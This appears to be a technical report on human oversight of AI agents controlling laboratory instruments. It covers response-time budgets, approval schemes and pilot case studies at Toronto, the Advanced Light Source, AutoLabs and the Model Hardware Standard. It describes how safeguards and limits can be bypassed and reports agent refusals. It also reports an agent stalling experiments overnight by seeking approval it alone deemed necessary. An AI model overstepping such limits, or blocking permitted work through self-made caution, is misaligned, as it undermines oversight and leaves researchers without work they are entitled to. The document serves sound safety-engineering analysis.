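In process engineering, the process safety time is the time from a fault to the hazardous event. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it by dividing the remaining margin by the rate of change, as in the earlier reactor example. They measure it from the alarm, whereas EEMUA's glossary entry *Process Safety Time*, which follows the standard IEC 61508, measures it from the failure. The difference is the detection time, and a laboratory that confuses the two can count minutes that have already passed as still available.

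With the feed still running, the vessel warms from 85 °C by 2 °C a minute and reaches its hard limit of 110 °C after (110 − 85) / 2 = 12.5 minutes. A flow sensor on the coolant line detects the failure within a minute, which leaves a time budget of 11.5 minutes. If the monitor relied only on the 90 °C limit, detection would take 2.5 minutes.

The table compares two operators, one 10 minutes away and the other 2 minutes away, starting from the moment of failure. It assumes the fixed program doesn't act.

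| Step | Duration | Operator off site | Operator on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 min | 1 min, 87 °C | 1 min, 87 °C |
| Notification | 0.5 min | 1.5 min, 88 °C | 1.5 min, 88 °C |
| Travel | 10 or 2 min | 11.5 min, 108 °C | 3.5 min, 92 °C |
| Understanding | 2 min | 13.5 min, 112 °C | 5.5 min, 96 °C |
| Correction takes effect | 3 min | 16.5 min, 118 °C | 8.5 min, 102 °C |

The off-site operator needs 16.5 minutes, so she can't be the safeguard. Calling her in could also make the accident worse, because she would enter the room one minute before the vessel reached 110 °C. In a similar case, described in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the operator had a colleague phone the two off-site owners at 1:23 p.m. and ask them to return. Both did. The reactor exploded at 1:33 p.m. and killed one of them in the control room.

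The on-site operator needs 8.5 minutes, which leaves a margin of four minutes that she could use up by sleeping through the first call. She also would not qualify as the safeguard under industrial rules of thumb. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, recommends allowing a person at most half the process safety time to respond. He also recommends that this allowance exceed 10 minutes for work at the equipment, or 5 minutes for work done entirely from a control room. Within that time, the person must diagnose the problem, correct it and move to safety.

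Half of 12.5 minutes is 6.25, so the vessel fails both tests for work at the equipment. EEMUA 191, the alarm guide mentioned earlier, has an even stricter minimum of about 20 to 30 minutes for an alarm that counts as a safety layer, according to Akintoye and Harrow.

These thresholds rest on judgement. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, discusses the same 50% rule for automatic safety functions and says it seems to reflect a view of how cautious to be. A laboratory with good drill data could defend a different fraction, but having no margin would be harder to defend because takeover times vary widely in driving experiments.

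The straight-line estimate can also be wrong. The vessel warms at a constant rate only while the reaction uses up the feed as fast as it arrives. If a lot of feed has built up, the reaction speeds up as it heats. If its rate doubles with every 10 °C, a common rule of thumb, the vessel would go from 85 °C to 110 °C in about 6 minutes, and the on-site operator would be too late as well.

Akintoye and Harrow therefore checked their estimates by simulating three faults in the plant's xylene purification unit: loss of refrigerant, a blocked vapour outlet and a falling liquid level. In all three, the time available to respond was well below the EEMUA minimum, and they concluded that none of the alarms could serve as a safety layer. The results come from a model of one plant, but they show that even professionally designed alarms can leave people too little time.

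A better design for the vessel removes the operator's deadline. If the fixed program closes the feed valve after one minute, when the vessel is at 87 °C and no more than 15% of the full charge is unreacted, the formula from the specification gives a peak of 87 + 15 = 102 °C without cooling. The operator can then take an hour to arrive. This works only if the valve closes, the agent has kept to the feed limit, and a calorimeter test has shown that the mixture is stable at 102 °C.

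### What the operator needs to see

The state record should let her take over without reading the agent's whole history. For the vessel, it might look like this at 2:14:30 a.m.:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Last confirmed state | Contents at 88 °C, both probes agree; stirrer at 400 rpm on its shaft sensor; no coolant flow since 2:13 |
| Actions in progress | Feed valve told to close at 2:14; robot arm putting down a vial |
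| Attempts so far | Controller opened the coolant valve fully; flow did not return |
| Unknowns | Whether the feed valve has closed; why the coolant stopped |
| Time left | 110 °C at 2:25:30 if feed is still entering; stay out of the room after 2:20 |

The distinction between a command and a confirmed result may be the most important part of a handover record. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) describes a caramel colouring reactor in Louisville, Kentucky, whose vent valve closed by itself in November 2024. A minute later the control system commanded the valve to open fully, but it stayed shut, so a record that listed only commands would have shown it as open. Because the plant didn't record the valve's actual position, investigators had to work it out afterwards from video and other data.

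Two people died when the reactor burst 18 minutes after the valve closed. The staff had more time than the toluene vessel allows, and they were already on site. They saw the abnormal pressure and temperature on their screens. A technician tried to free the valve with a wrench, and others tried to work out the cause from a control room 40 feet from the reactor. The plant's procedures required everyone to evacuate once the reactor passed its safe operating limits, but the staff were poorly trained on those limits and there was no alarm for them.

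A countdown to the hard limit can encourage people to keep trying until the last minute. The record should therefore include an earlier time by which people should leave and after which no one should enter, so that a person can get clear before the limit.

Attaching instructions to each alarm also helps. Bridges recommends a short guide that covers the immediate action, how to tell whether the alarm is real, how to find and fix the cause, and how to work around the problem. The procedures in use at T2 had no emergency instructions for a loss of cooling, although an earlier version did.

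The agent's explanation in the record may be wrong. The microscope agent described earlier attributed faulty images to a bad position when the cause was a jammed motor, and an operator who read that explanation first might have looked for the fault in the wrong place. Software should record the measurements directly from the instruments, with the agent's explanation in a separate section after them, labelled as a guess. How much detail to show is unsettled. *Safe-SDL* treats the design of such displays and the training of their users as research questions.

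### When the agent should ask for approval

People can also control the agent before anything goes wrong. A laboratory can have a person approve each action, approve a whole plan once, or intervene only in exceptional cases.

| Scheme | Main cost | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Waiting time and fading attention | The next action doesn't start |
| Approval of a whole plan | The plan may no longer fit the conditions | The plan doesn't start |
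| Intervention by exception | Reliance on the monitor and the time budget | The equipment must reach and hold a safe state alone |

Requiring approval before each action takes up a scientist's time and delays the work, though it seems the safest option. If the vessel's 12 approved runs have 40 commands each, the agent asks for approval 480 times. At 30 seconds per decision, that takes four hours of the scientist's attention. If each request waits five minutes for her, the campaign is delayed by 40 hours. Delay can also be hazardous, for example when the agent has started a feed and needs permission to turn up the cooling, so actions that make the equipment safer shouldn't need approval.

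Some instruments collect data too fast for a person to keep up. *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop* (Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports that data collection at LCLS-II, an X-ray laser in California, has outpaced experiments steered by people. Where people can keep up, they may approve requests without thinking about them. *Safe-SDL* warns that this can happen as the agent gets faster and knows more than the person supervising it. After 300 harmless requests, a scientist is likely to approve the next one without reading it properly.

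*PUDA* (2026) describes software that connects AI agents to laboratory hardware and reserves human approval for riskier commands. The agent drafts a protocol, explains what it intends to do and can wait for approval before it moves an instrument, applies a voltage, heats a reactor or uses up a sample. For the toluene vessel, that list would cover almost everything the agent does. A narrower rule would require approval only for actions that no later command can undo, such as adding a catalyst.

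Approving a whole plan takes much less time than approving each action, and the scientist can see how the steps fit together. But she has to anticipate what might change. If a colleague changes the solvent after she signs, the approval still contains the old temperature limit. An approval should therefore list the conditions it depends on, and the software should check them again just before each run. This also applies to a single action approved 20 minutes earlier.

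Intervention by exception requires the least attention from a person on a night when nothing goes wrong. However, it depends on the monitor detecting each exceedance and on the person having enough time to respond.

Combining these approaches makes more sense than relying on any one of them. The scientist approves the plan and its limits, the software requires approval again before irreversible steps, and monitors handle the rest. Bridges doesn't count an operator as a safeguard against her own mistake, because the tiredness or missing knowledge that caused it is probably still there. By the same reasoning, the scientist who approved a plan shouldn't be the only person on call to judge whether it has gone wrong.

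Handing control back to the agent is also a kind of approval. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a driving-simulator study, participants returned control once they had stabilised the car and believed it was safe. A laboratory operator may have moved plates, changed tubing or added solvent, and the agent's memory won't include those changes. The software should read the equipment's state again, and the operator should confirm anything the sensors can't measure and record the cause of the fault. *PUDA* lets an agent inspect errors, reset a device if a reviewed reset command exists, and revise its next protocol. That is reasonable for a disconnected camera, but after a cooling failure a person should decide whether the agent may continue.

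### Which steps have experimental support

The strongest laboratory evidence covers the step where the person acts. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026), people steered a robot arm remotely after simulated faults. They watched through a camera on the arm's wrist and moved the arm with a 3D mouse, a knob that can be pushed and twisted in every direction. They had to finish an interrupted vial transfer, fetch a missing vial holder, or pick up a fallen vial.

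The first study compared two ways of controlling the arm in 86 trials with six people. In one, the knob controlled every movement and rotation. In the other, separate keys controlled two of the rotations, which made accidental tilting less likely. With the separate keys, people finished about 26 seconds sooner on average, and success on the interrupted transfer rose from 71% to 86%. The time saving is the firmer result, because the rise in success amounts to two more successes in 14 attempts.

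In the second study, eight people each made 12 attempts to steer the camera around obstacles and line it up with a marker. More than half of the attempts in the first two rounds failed, mostly because people overextended the arm or moved it into a position where they couldn't control it properly. By the sixth round, everyone succeeded. A laboratory that first tries its remote controls during a real fault should therefore expect its operators to struggle.

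Wu and colleagues then demonstrated two routes and asked people to copy them, and failures briefly returned. The longer route, at 755 millimetres, lifted the arm first to keep it clear of a vial holder. When people tried to copy it, they averaged only 373 millimetres, so they were taking shortcuts. Software therefore has to enforce any route that matters for safety. People were also about twice as fast as in their unguided attempts, but those came first, so practice may explain much of the gain.

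The participants knew they were about to take over, and no agent was competing with them. The study therefore doesn't test detection, notification, acceptance or the return of control. Manufacturers specify how fast their emergency stops respond, and the accidents at T2 and Givaudan show what some omissions can lead to. But the numbered commands, the five-part state record, the escalation times and the combined approval scheme are based on engineering judgement.

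Bridges wants sites to use drills to support their claims about human response. He asks for enough practice to bring the chance of a late or failed response below 10%, which may mean one drill per operator per alarm each year. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10% takes 29 consecutive drills without a late or failed response. A laboratory with four operators, each doing one drill per year, would need more than seven years to complete them, and would probably have replaced the agent and some of the operators by then.

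## Published studies of agents on real instruments

The November 2026 University of Toronto study by Liu and colleagues includes a log of a real campaign on its LC-MS instrument. Such a log can show which safeguards an agent ran into and what people did when a safeguard hindered them.

The chemists were looking for the best oxidant to turn p-toluidine into an azo dye. The agent proposed testing six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls, in 28 wells of a plate, and chemists reviewed the design. People filled the wells by hand, let the reactions run for 16 hours and stopped them. The agent then decided which well to inject from next, interpreted the results and ranked the oxidants. Each injection used 0.2 microlitres of a finished sample, so a poor decision would mostly waste instrument time.

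### Limits on the Toronto agent

The system has three layers. Researchers and the agent share a project room, an online workspace with the plan, the results and a chat. The agent interprets data and proposes measurements. Laboratory services check each proposal, and only they can pass it to the instrument. A request to inject a well goes through these checks:

1. Software on the laboratory server checks the request's format, the emergency stop, the execution switch and the campaign limits.
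2. The record system confirms that the sample exists and that the researcher has access to its project, then opens a measurement record.
3. A service on the instrument's own computer claims the instrument and checks that the method is on the approved list, the queue has room and the instrument is ready.
4. The software polls the instrument straight after submission, so a run that fails to start shows up at once.

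The agent drafts the campaign limits from the researcher's requirements. The limits cover the objective, the measure of success, the method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted wells. Once the researcher approves them, the agent can submit wells without asking again. If the researcher does not approve them, the plan remains a draft, which the agent can revise and resubmit.

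The execution switch is separate, and the researcher can turn it off at any time, but it's not entirely clear what that stops. In one place, Liu and colleagues describe the switch as controlling autonomous operation in general. In another, they list only two permissions it grants: registering a plate and submitting single injections directly. A laboratory that copies the design should make sure turning off the switch also halts an approved campaign.

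The claim, which is the reservation described earlier, is cooperative. It binds only programs that request it, so a person can still start a run in the manufacturer's software. The approved-method list contains the acquisition programs that the laboratory accepts. Each campaign must use a single method, because peak areas measured with different methods aren't comparable.

The emergency stop blocks new submissions and keeps new results from waking the agent until someone releases it, but it lets an injection that has already started finish. That is reasonable for a seven-minute chromatography run, but a similar stop on the toluene vessel would leave the feed pump running. The description of the stop doesn't mention runs already waiting in the queue, which can hold 20.

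The laboratory server enforces the limits on wells and injections, with no second check at the instrument. A program that reached the instrument's computer by another route could exceed the injection limit if it used an approved method. Liu and colleagues say the agent has no such route, but repeating the check at the instrument would better protect against a mistake in the network set-up.

### Twelve refusals in 52 minutes

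All 12 automatic refusals came in the first 52 minutes. They fall into four groups:

| Kind of problem | What the agent tried to do | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Inject a sample while the execution switch was off | 1 |
| Records | Create a second set of campaign limits for the same experiment | 2 |
| Duplication | Repeat an identical call | 3 |
| Duplication | Submit a well already in the queue | 3 |
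| Shared equipment | Submit a run while another session held the claim | 2 |
| Shared equipment | Add a run to a full queue | 1 |

Nine of these refusals came from the server, and the other three came from the service on the instrument's computer. After the team exported this record, the service refused one more request because someone was operating the instrument directly in the manufacturer's software.

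Half of the refusals concerned duplicates, which matter because three repeat injections would have used up 15% of the original limit of 20. Only the first row clearly involves an agent acting without permission. The agent responded well to that refusal, posting the request in the project room so that the researcher could review it and turn on the switch.

The agent never requested a forbidden well, an unapproved method or an injection over the limit, so the campaign didn't test whether the software would have refused.

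The campaign's injection limit also counted only 20 of the 32 injections the instrument made. The other 12 were a solvent blank during method development and 11 single injections made before the researcher approved the campaign. A limit meant to protect a scarce sample or a worn column should count injections from the time the agent first gets access to the instrument.

### Changing the limit during the run

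About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so someone wrote the new limit directly into the campaign record, outside the approval workflow. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their system but don't say who made the entry.

The change was probably harmless, because the researcher had the authority to approve the original limit and a few more injections of finished samples endanger nobody. It was also barely needed, since the campaign used exactly 20 injections. The higher limit would have mattered only at the end, when the researcher asked for two failed wells to be run again. The campaign finished without usable data from either well.

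The way the limit changed is more worrying than the new number. The software compares each request with the campaign record, so it would enforce 30 as strictly as 20, even if nobody had approved the change. If the toluene vessel's software worked this way, someone could raise its limit from 90 °C to 100 °C during a run without repeating the hazard analysis it was based on.

Forbidding all changes would probably lead to more workarounds, because scientists learn things during a run. The researcher also could not have started a second campaign alongside the first, because the software allows only one set of limits per experiment.

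An amendment step could hold new submissions while the researcher compares the old and new limits, then record who approved the change and why. Each version of the limits needs a number so that the log shows which version applied to each injection. A lowered limit could take effect at once. Only the approval software should be able to write to the record. For a safety limit, it should also require a new check of the reason for the old value.

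The researcher's request also changed the objective, which was originally to find the best conditions with a limited number of injections. Once every well had to be measured, the agent still chose the order and the repeats, but it no longer decided which wells to skip.

Liu and colleagues therefore tested that decision by replaying stored data. In each replay, a simulator returned the earlier result for each well the agent selected, up to a limit that ranged from 1 to 28 injections across replays. The agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the best condition in all 14 replays that allowed eight or more injections. It typically reached the best well at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

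In the one replay with a limit of 28, however, the agent went through the plate in order and didn't reach the best well until its 21st injection. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that raising a limit can change an agent's strategy, which the person approving an amendment should consider along with the extra permissions.

### How much one campaign can establish

During the longest period without a message from the researcher (8 hours 27 minutes), the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. *AgentChemist* (2026), which describes a robotic platform for titration and weighing, similarly reports up to eight hours of operation without human intervention.

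These periods show that an agent can keep working without prompts, but the Toronto log for this period records no event that required a person to take over. A researcher who sends no messages may still be watching the instrument's status on a screen.

The sample was also small. The agent submitted 31 injections, none of which used an unapproved method. Even if these were independent tests, its true rate of choosing an unapproved method could be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. All 31 were on one plate and one instrument, so they are weak evidence of how often the agent would go wrong elsewhere.

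A single campaign is better evidence about mechanisms. One refusal shows that the execution switch can block a request on a real instrument. People can also get around the approval step, as one direct entry in the record shows, and they may do so when it lacks a function they need. But the absence of such an entry wouldn't have shown that the record was secure.

Liu and colleagues report that nobody used the emergency stop or the button that cancels the agent's current turn, so both are untested. They also haven't run a campaign in which a predefined condition pauses the work until a person decides whether to resume. The checks are operational and don't assess whether a proposed experiment is chemically hazardous. The team leaves a single log of sample preparation, instrument use, the agent's choices and human interventions to future work.

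The simulator would be an easy place to start testing. It reproduces the queue and the claim, and the replays used the same submission checks as the real campaign. Testers could press the emergency stop with several runs waiting, or instruct the agent to request a forbidden well. They would still need to test the real instrument, because simulator tests can't show whether a command stopped the hardware.

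### Approving a whole plan at a particle accelerator

Osprey is a framework for building agents that work with control systems. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses it at the Advanced Light Source, an accelerator that supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. One bad command can interrupt the beam and disrupt dozens of experiments, typically for at least 30 minutes and sometimes for hours.

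Many agents choose each action only after seeing the result of the previous one. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) argue that such agents can lose track of the objective and give people few opportunities to step in before a consequential action. Their system, Osprey, writes the whole plan before calling any tool, including what each step needs and produces. An operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps.

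When the plan requires commands to the machine, the agent writes a Python script. The software analyses the code, and an operator must approve it before it can run with write access. Scripts that only read and analyse data don't need this approval.

The Advanced Light Source's control system has more than 230,000 channels, each a named value such as a magnet setting or a temperature. Osprey lets a facility set a permitted range for a channel and list the channels that the agent may or may not write to. Because these limits apply to individual channels, they can miss unsafe combinations of settings.

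Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, describe a test on the running accelerator. A user asked the agent to vary the gaps in the insertion devices, magnets that affect both the electron beam and the light it produces, while measuring the height of the beam. The work went as follows:

1. The agent found the relevant channels and looked up the smallest and largest gap of each device over the past three days.
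2. It wrote a script to move each device between those two values in 30 steps, then back again.
3. The script waited five seconds at each step and measured the beam five times.
4. The agent plotted the results, which showed no significant difference between the two directions.

The user sensibly based the range on recent operation, which kept each device to gaps it had reached in the previous three days. The script needed only one operator approval, which covered about 60 movements of each device.

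The scan took about an hour. Hellert and colleagues report that the preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, which they describe as a saving of two orders of magnitude. The comparison covers one task, and the manual time is their estimate of how long such work usually takes.

The paper also says the system strictly upheld the operators' safety constraints, but it reports no blocked commands, rejected plans or mistakes that an operator caught. The test therefore shows that the workflow can produce a successful experiment, but not whether the channel limits or the operator would have stopped a bad one.

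In the framework paper, Hellert and colleagues also describe short typed commands that let operators turn on plan review or change which actions need approval during a session. These are convenient, but an operator in a hurry could use them to relax the review of their own plan. The Advanced Light Source is configured to require approval for every write, and a facility with a similar policy should ensure that a typed command can't override it.

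Osprey has since spread to several accelerators, according to *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a perspective from the Advanced Photon Source in Illinois. The paper describes a gate in Osprey that filters commands and checks authorisation, scope and limits before a tool call reaches the hardware. Because these checks are built into the platform, developers don't have to write them again for each new tool.

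Du and colleagues also want limits enforced outside the model. They suggest placing a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway would allow reading by default and writing only to the channels a task requires. This restriction would hold even if the agent wrote a script that opened its own connection.

They also want locks placed at the closest point that agents, control screens and other scripts share. This would address the gap in Toronto's cooperative claim, which a person using the manufacturer's software doesn't have to request.

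### Human review before the robot starts

Plan approval works only if the reviewer spots the mistakes. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has some evidence on this from AutoLabs, an agent that turns a chemist's request into a procedure for a liquid-handling robot called Big Kahuna. AutoLabs drafts the steps, checks its own work and shows the result to a person. Code that is mostly rule-based then translates the steps into the robot's instruction file, and a person verifies the steps before the run. The agent doesn't control the robot while it runs.

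*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) includes the robot's limits, such as vial sizes and parameter ranges, in the agent's instructions, but acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee compliance. The model could forget its instructions in long conversations, which is one reason the team added the self-checks. According to *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), the team also divided the work among several agents, each with its own instructions, to reduce this forgetting.

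The team compared the agent's procedures for five experiments with ones written by people. It tried 20 configurations, ten times each, using GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are old models by 2026 standards. Full use of o3-mini, the reasoning model, cut errors in chemical amounts by 75% with a single agent and 83% with several.

Agents had particular trouble with requests that left something unsaid. They often omitted a required cooling step to 25 °C when the request didn't state it, with about half of the values missing, but rarely when it did. A calculation tool didn't always help. In one experiment, an agent entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", so the tool used the wrong concentration.

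Human help had mixed results. Three data scientists and software engineers with little chemistry knowledge answered the agent's questions. For the simpler experiments, the resulting procedures were less accurate than those produced when an automatic reply told the agent to use its best judgement. A reviewer who doesn't know the chemistry may therefore add errors instead of removing them.

A systems engineer who knew the robot well improved most of the procedures but still missed several mistakes:

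- missing stir-rate commands in one experiment
- caps and stir rates assigned to the wrong plates in another
- a stir rate of zero and an unnecessary delay in a third

Rock-Torcivia reports that the delay disabled a timed experiment. Missing stirring could be more serious in the toluene vessel.

Results from one engineer can't establish how often expert reviewers miss mistakes in general. But simple rules could catch several of these mistakes, such as a rule requiring a stir rate for every plate that needs stirring. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest combining expert oversight of the experiment's design with automated checks of such details. The same division makes sense for Osprey, where an operator may have to review a script that will run for an hour.

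There is less physical evidence than the number of configurations suggests. According to Rock-Torcivia, the robot fully executed two of the five experiments. Most of the scores therefore measure how closely a written procedure matched the reference rather than the results in the vials.

### Where people intervened

The three systems differ in who can change the limits and when a person acts:

| | Toronto | Advanced Light Source | Pacific Northwest |
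|---|---|---|---|
| Main limits | Software checks on the server and the instrument's computer | Channel limits and approval before writes | Instructions to the model and human review |
| Who can change them | The researcher, through approval; someone also changed the record directly | The facility sets channel limits; operators can adjust approval settings | Whoever maintains the instructions |
| Refusals reported | 12, plus one later | None | None; self-checks revise the drafts |
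| When a person acts | Before the campaign, about 20 minutes into it and after the last injection | Before commands reach the machine | During drafting and before the run |

Toronto's checks leave the researcher with the least routine work, because software compares each request with existing limits. They also make access to the campaign record critical. At the Advanced Light Source, a person has another chance to catch a mistake before the machine moves, but only if they understand the plan and the code. AutoLabs depends even more on its reviewer, because the model may not follow the limits in its instructions.

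None of these cases includes a person taking control from an agent partway through an operation. The Toronto researcher intervened during the campaign, but only to give the agent more work and a higher limit. Measuring a handover would require drills like those described earlier.

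## Reports from the Model Hardware Standard pilots

A laboratory that combines several makers' instruments usually needs custom software to connect them, and someone has to work out the operating limits again each time. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, previewed the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification for this work. MHS began as a collaboration with Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute. Early partners used it to connect agents to liquid handlers, robot arms, microscopes and lasers, and some of them published accounts of what happened.

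MHS gives each device a standard driver, so software can control every device through the same basic commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set one. Someone who knows the device adds tags in ordinary language, directly or by answering an agent's questions. A tag might give the weight of a robot arm, which an agent couldn't work out from the code. The driver uses these tags to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits apply. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Tests New Way For Claude To Work With Robots* gives the example of a manufacturer that limits the speed and angles at which an agent may move a heavy arm.

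SiLA 2 files can also state a minimum and maximum, but an MHS file is meant for an AI model to read. The agent can then send commands one at a time or write them into a code file, which can run for hours, or faster than the model can reason, without input from the agent at each step.

The command names do not reliably indicate risk. The blog post *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that a "read" can start a measurement that uses up material. A laboratory that lets an agent read freely but restricts its writes could therefore still lose a scarce sample.

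### What enforces the limits

QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, makes the strongest claim about enforcement. Its *Holding the Light* (2026) states that MHS enforces each device's declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops "at the hardware interface, independent of the model". QuEra's press release (2026) states more weakly that agents operate within these limits "by default", which leaves open whether someone can switch the limits off. Anthropic promises enforced limits in its announcement but doesn't explain what enforces them.

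"Hardware interface" could mean the driver or the instrument itself. A limit in the driver would apply to code files the agent has written. Like other software limits, it would not apply to commands entered on the front panel or sent by a script that opens its own connection. In the pilot at Carnegie Mellon University, the plate reader had no programming interface, so the agent's software had to use the manufacturer's on-screen controls. Another program that can click the same buttons could bypass a check in the driver.

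The limit also has to be correct. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 paper on AI agents, notes that a common driver can't infer accurate limits or guarantee that the tags are complete.

The closest thing to a public test of the safeguards is the Carnegie Mellon trial described earlier, in which the system blocked six induced faults. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* credits MHS with blocking them and names the agent's model as Claude Opus 4.8. But it isn't clear which layer stopped each fault. A driver can detect an unreachable device without an AI model, whereas detecting a rotated plate probably requires interpreting a camera image. If the agent interpreted the image, the result doesn't support the claim that the limits are independent of the model.

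On 20 November 2026, Anthropic's page still listed the open-source release as a future step. NDTV Profit reports that the company declined to give a timeline. Outsiders therefore can't read the specification to see how a driver handles an out-of-range command, and no independent test appears to have been published.

### A laser locked to the wrong mode

QuEra's pilot produced the most data. The company's computers control atoms with lasers that must hold an exact frequency. Feedback circuits continuously correct small drifts, and a laser is "locked" while they keep it at that frequency.

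The laser in the pilot can settle only at certain frequencies, called modes. A large disturbance can push it into a different mode, where the feedback holds it steady and the lock looks normal, but the frequency is wrong for the atoms. Resetting the controls to their old positions doesn't bring the laser back. Someone has to move a coarse control past a threshold, then ease it back until the laser settles into the right mode.

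A monitor that checks only whether the laser is steady can't detect this exceedance. QuEra's recovery program therefore uses a second kind of measurement:

1. It reads the instruments and classifies the disturbance, without being told the cause.
2. It runs a recovery to match. A small shift needs one or two adjustments, while a large one needs a sweep of the coarse control.
3. It checks the signal that shows whether the laser is locked.
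4. It compares the laser's wavelength with an absolute reference.
5. It reports success only if the laser is locked and the wavelength is right.

QuEra tested the program on seven kinds of disturbance, 100 times each. The program recovered the right lock in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%) and did not report success in the other five. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for the easier disturbances and roughly 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest. An expert takes 5 to 10 minutes and might first have to drive to the laboratory.

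A handover depends on the program not claiming success when it has failed, because nobody would be called after a false success. The program reported all five of its failures correctly, but five is a small sample. Even if the failures were independent, the true rate of correct reporting could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence, and they may not be independent, because QuEra traced all five to one condition of the test rig. The wavelength check may also have caught wrong locks during trials that later succeeded, but QuEra gives no count of those.

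The company says the laser was always back on target before the next trial. It doesn't say whether the program tried again or a person helped, so the trials don't show what happens after the program stops trying.

A 0.7% failure rate could still mean frequent calls for human help. The laser lock dropped 1.6 times an hour before QuEra improved it. At that rate, if ordinary drops were as hard to fix as the test faults, one laser would need help about every four days, and a group of ten about every nine hours.

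According to noze, QuEra also used the same set of induced disturbances during development and in the final test. The laser changed modes by itself another 43 times, and the system recovered each time. These events are useful evidence because nobody chose them, but they happened over several weeks, so some may have tested earlier versions of the program.

### Writing the controller and being the controller

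Claude wrote the recovery program, but no AI model makes decisions when it runs. The program is ordinary software, so engineers can read it, keep a copy, repeat the 700 trials after every change, and go on using it when Anthropic replaces the model.

A test of an agent that stays in control is harder to reuse than a test of a fixed program. It applies to a particular model, set of instructions and history, and the same readings may lead to a different action next time. However, a fixed program can handle only the conditions its programmers covered. QuEra had this problem with an earlier script that four specialists wrote by hand. According to noze, that script worked 58% of the time.

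Having an agent write the controller still carries the risk of letting it control equipment, because Claude had to experiment on the laser to find out what worked. noze describes a loop of four steps, each done by a new instance of Claude: proposing an improvement, writing it into the script, running the script on the laser, and reading the log. The loop ran hundreds of times overnight, with nobody present, on a testbed worth about $0.7 million. The 99.3% figure applies to the finished program, not to how safely the agents behaved while developing it.

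QuEra says its engineers reviewed every step. Since the loop ran unattended, they must have done much of this review afterwards. Review afterwards can keep a bad program out of use, but it comes too late to stop a bad command during the night.

Claude stayed directly involved in the second job, tuning the lock. The quality of the lock depends on 12 settings that affect one another. Claude changed them, measured the noise across the whole spectrum, and used the result to choose the next change. Afterwards, the lock didn't drop once in about 19 hours, compared with roughly 30 drops expected at the old rate.

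QuEra then compared the agent's settings with a specialist's, using an instrument that the agent couldn't influence. The two matched across most of the range, and the agent also suppressed a source of noise that the specialist had missed. This is good evidence that the tuning worked, although it comes from one laser system.

Unusually, the agent was allowed to try settings during tuning that made the laser lose its lock, and the system detected each loss and restored earlier settings. None of roughly 12,500 evaluations made the laser change modes. This approach suits a laser on a testbed, where a lost lock delays work by a few seconds. It would be dangerous for the toluene vessel, because restoring the old pump setting doesn't remove the reagent already added.

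Some handovers in the pilot went unanswered. Both noze and *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* report that Claude often waited for a person's approval before an action it considered even slightly risky, and that some experiments stayed paused all night. QuEra's blog post and press release don't mention these pauses. The team reportedly preferred too much caution to too little, which is reasonable when the equipment can safely sit idle.

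These accounts suggest that the agent decided which actions needed approval, rather than following a written rule. If so, QuEra couldn't know in advance where the agent would stop, and a newer model might stop less often without anyone choosing that change. Listing the actions that always need approval and those that never do would make both the pauses and the risks more predictable.

### Bubbles at Genentech

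The biotechnology company Genentech used MHS to automate a test that measures the protein in a sample. Claude settled on pipetting speeds of about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for a thicker protein solution, and Genentech's experts considered both reasonable, according to noze. Claude also recovered by itself when the robot failed to pick up a tip.

Claude did worse with bubbles, which distort the volume drawn into the tip and interfere with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface. When a bubble caused an error, Claude changed the parameters and tried again in the same well, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. People had to explain that the problem was physical and that the robot should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run. Anthropic confirms that the researchers had to point out the physical cause, and presents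 the episode as a limitation of Claude's physical reasoning.

A limit on the number of retries would have helped more than a range check on speed or volume, since each retry may have been within the liquid handler's limits. For example, the software could allow one retry after a liquid error, then require a clean well or human intervention. A laboratory could write such a rule into the tags, but someone would have to know about the hazard first, and the software would have to count the retries.

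The people at Genentech gave the agent an explanation and left it in control. This kind of help requires someone to notice that the retries are making things worse. The accounts don't include the number of retries or how long it took anyone to step in. By contrast, NDTV Profit describes an Anthropic promotional video in which a Genentech scientist sends Claude a document describing an experiment and Claude carries it out autonomously. Both accounts can be true, but someone who saw only the video wouldn't know that an expert might be needed.

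### How much each pilot left to the agent

*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, drafted with AI help, is the main source for the other pilots. It draws on the partners' reports, so its details are second-hand.

At Carnegie Mellon, an agent measured how a response changed with concentration, using a dye in place of a drug. The highest concentrations saturated the signal, so the curve fitted the data poorly. Without human input, the agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre, and repeated the test on a fresh plate. The second curve was good. noze reports the same sequence.

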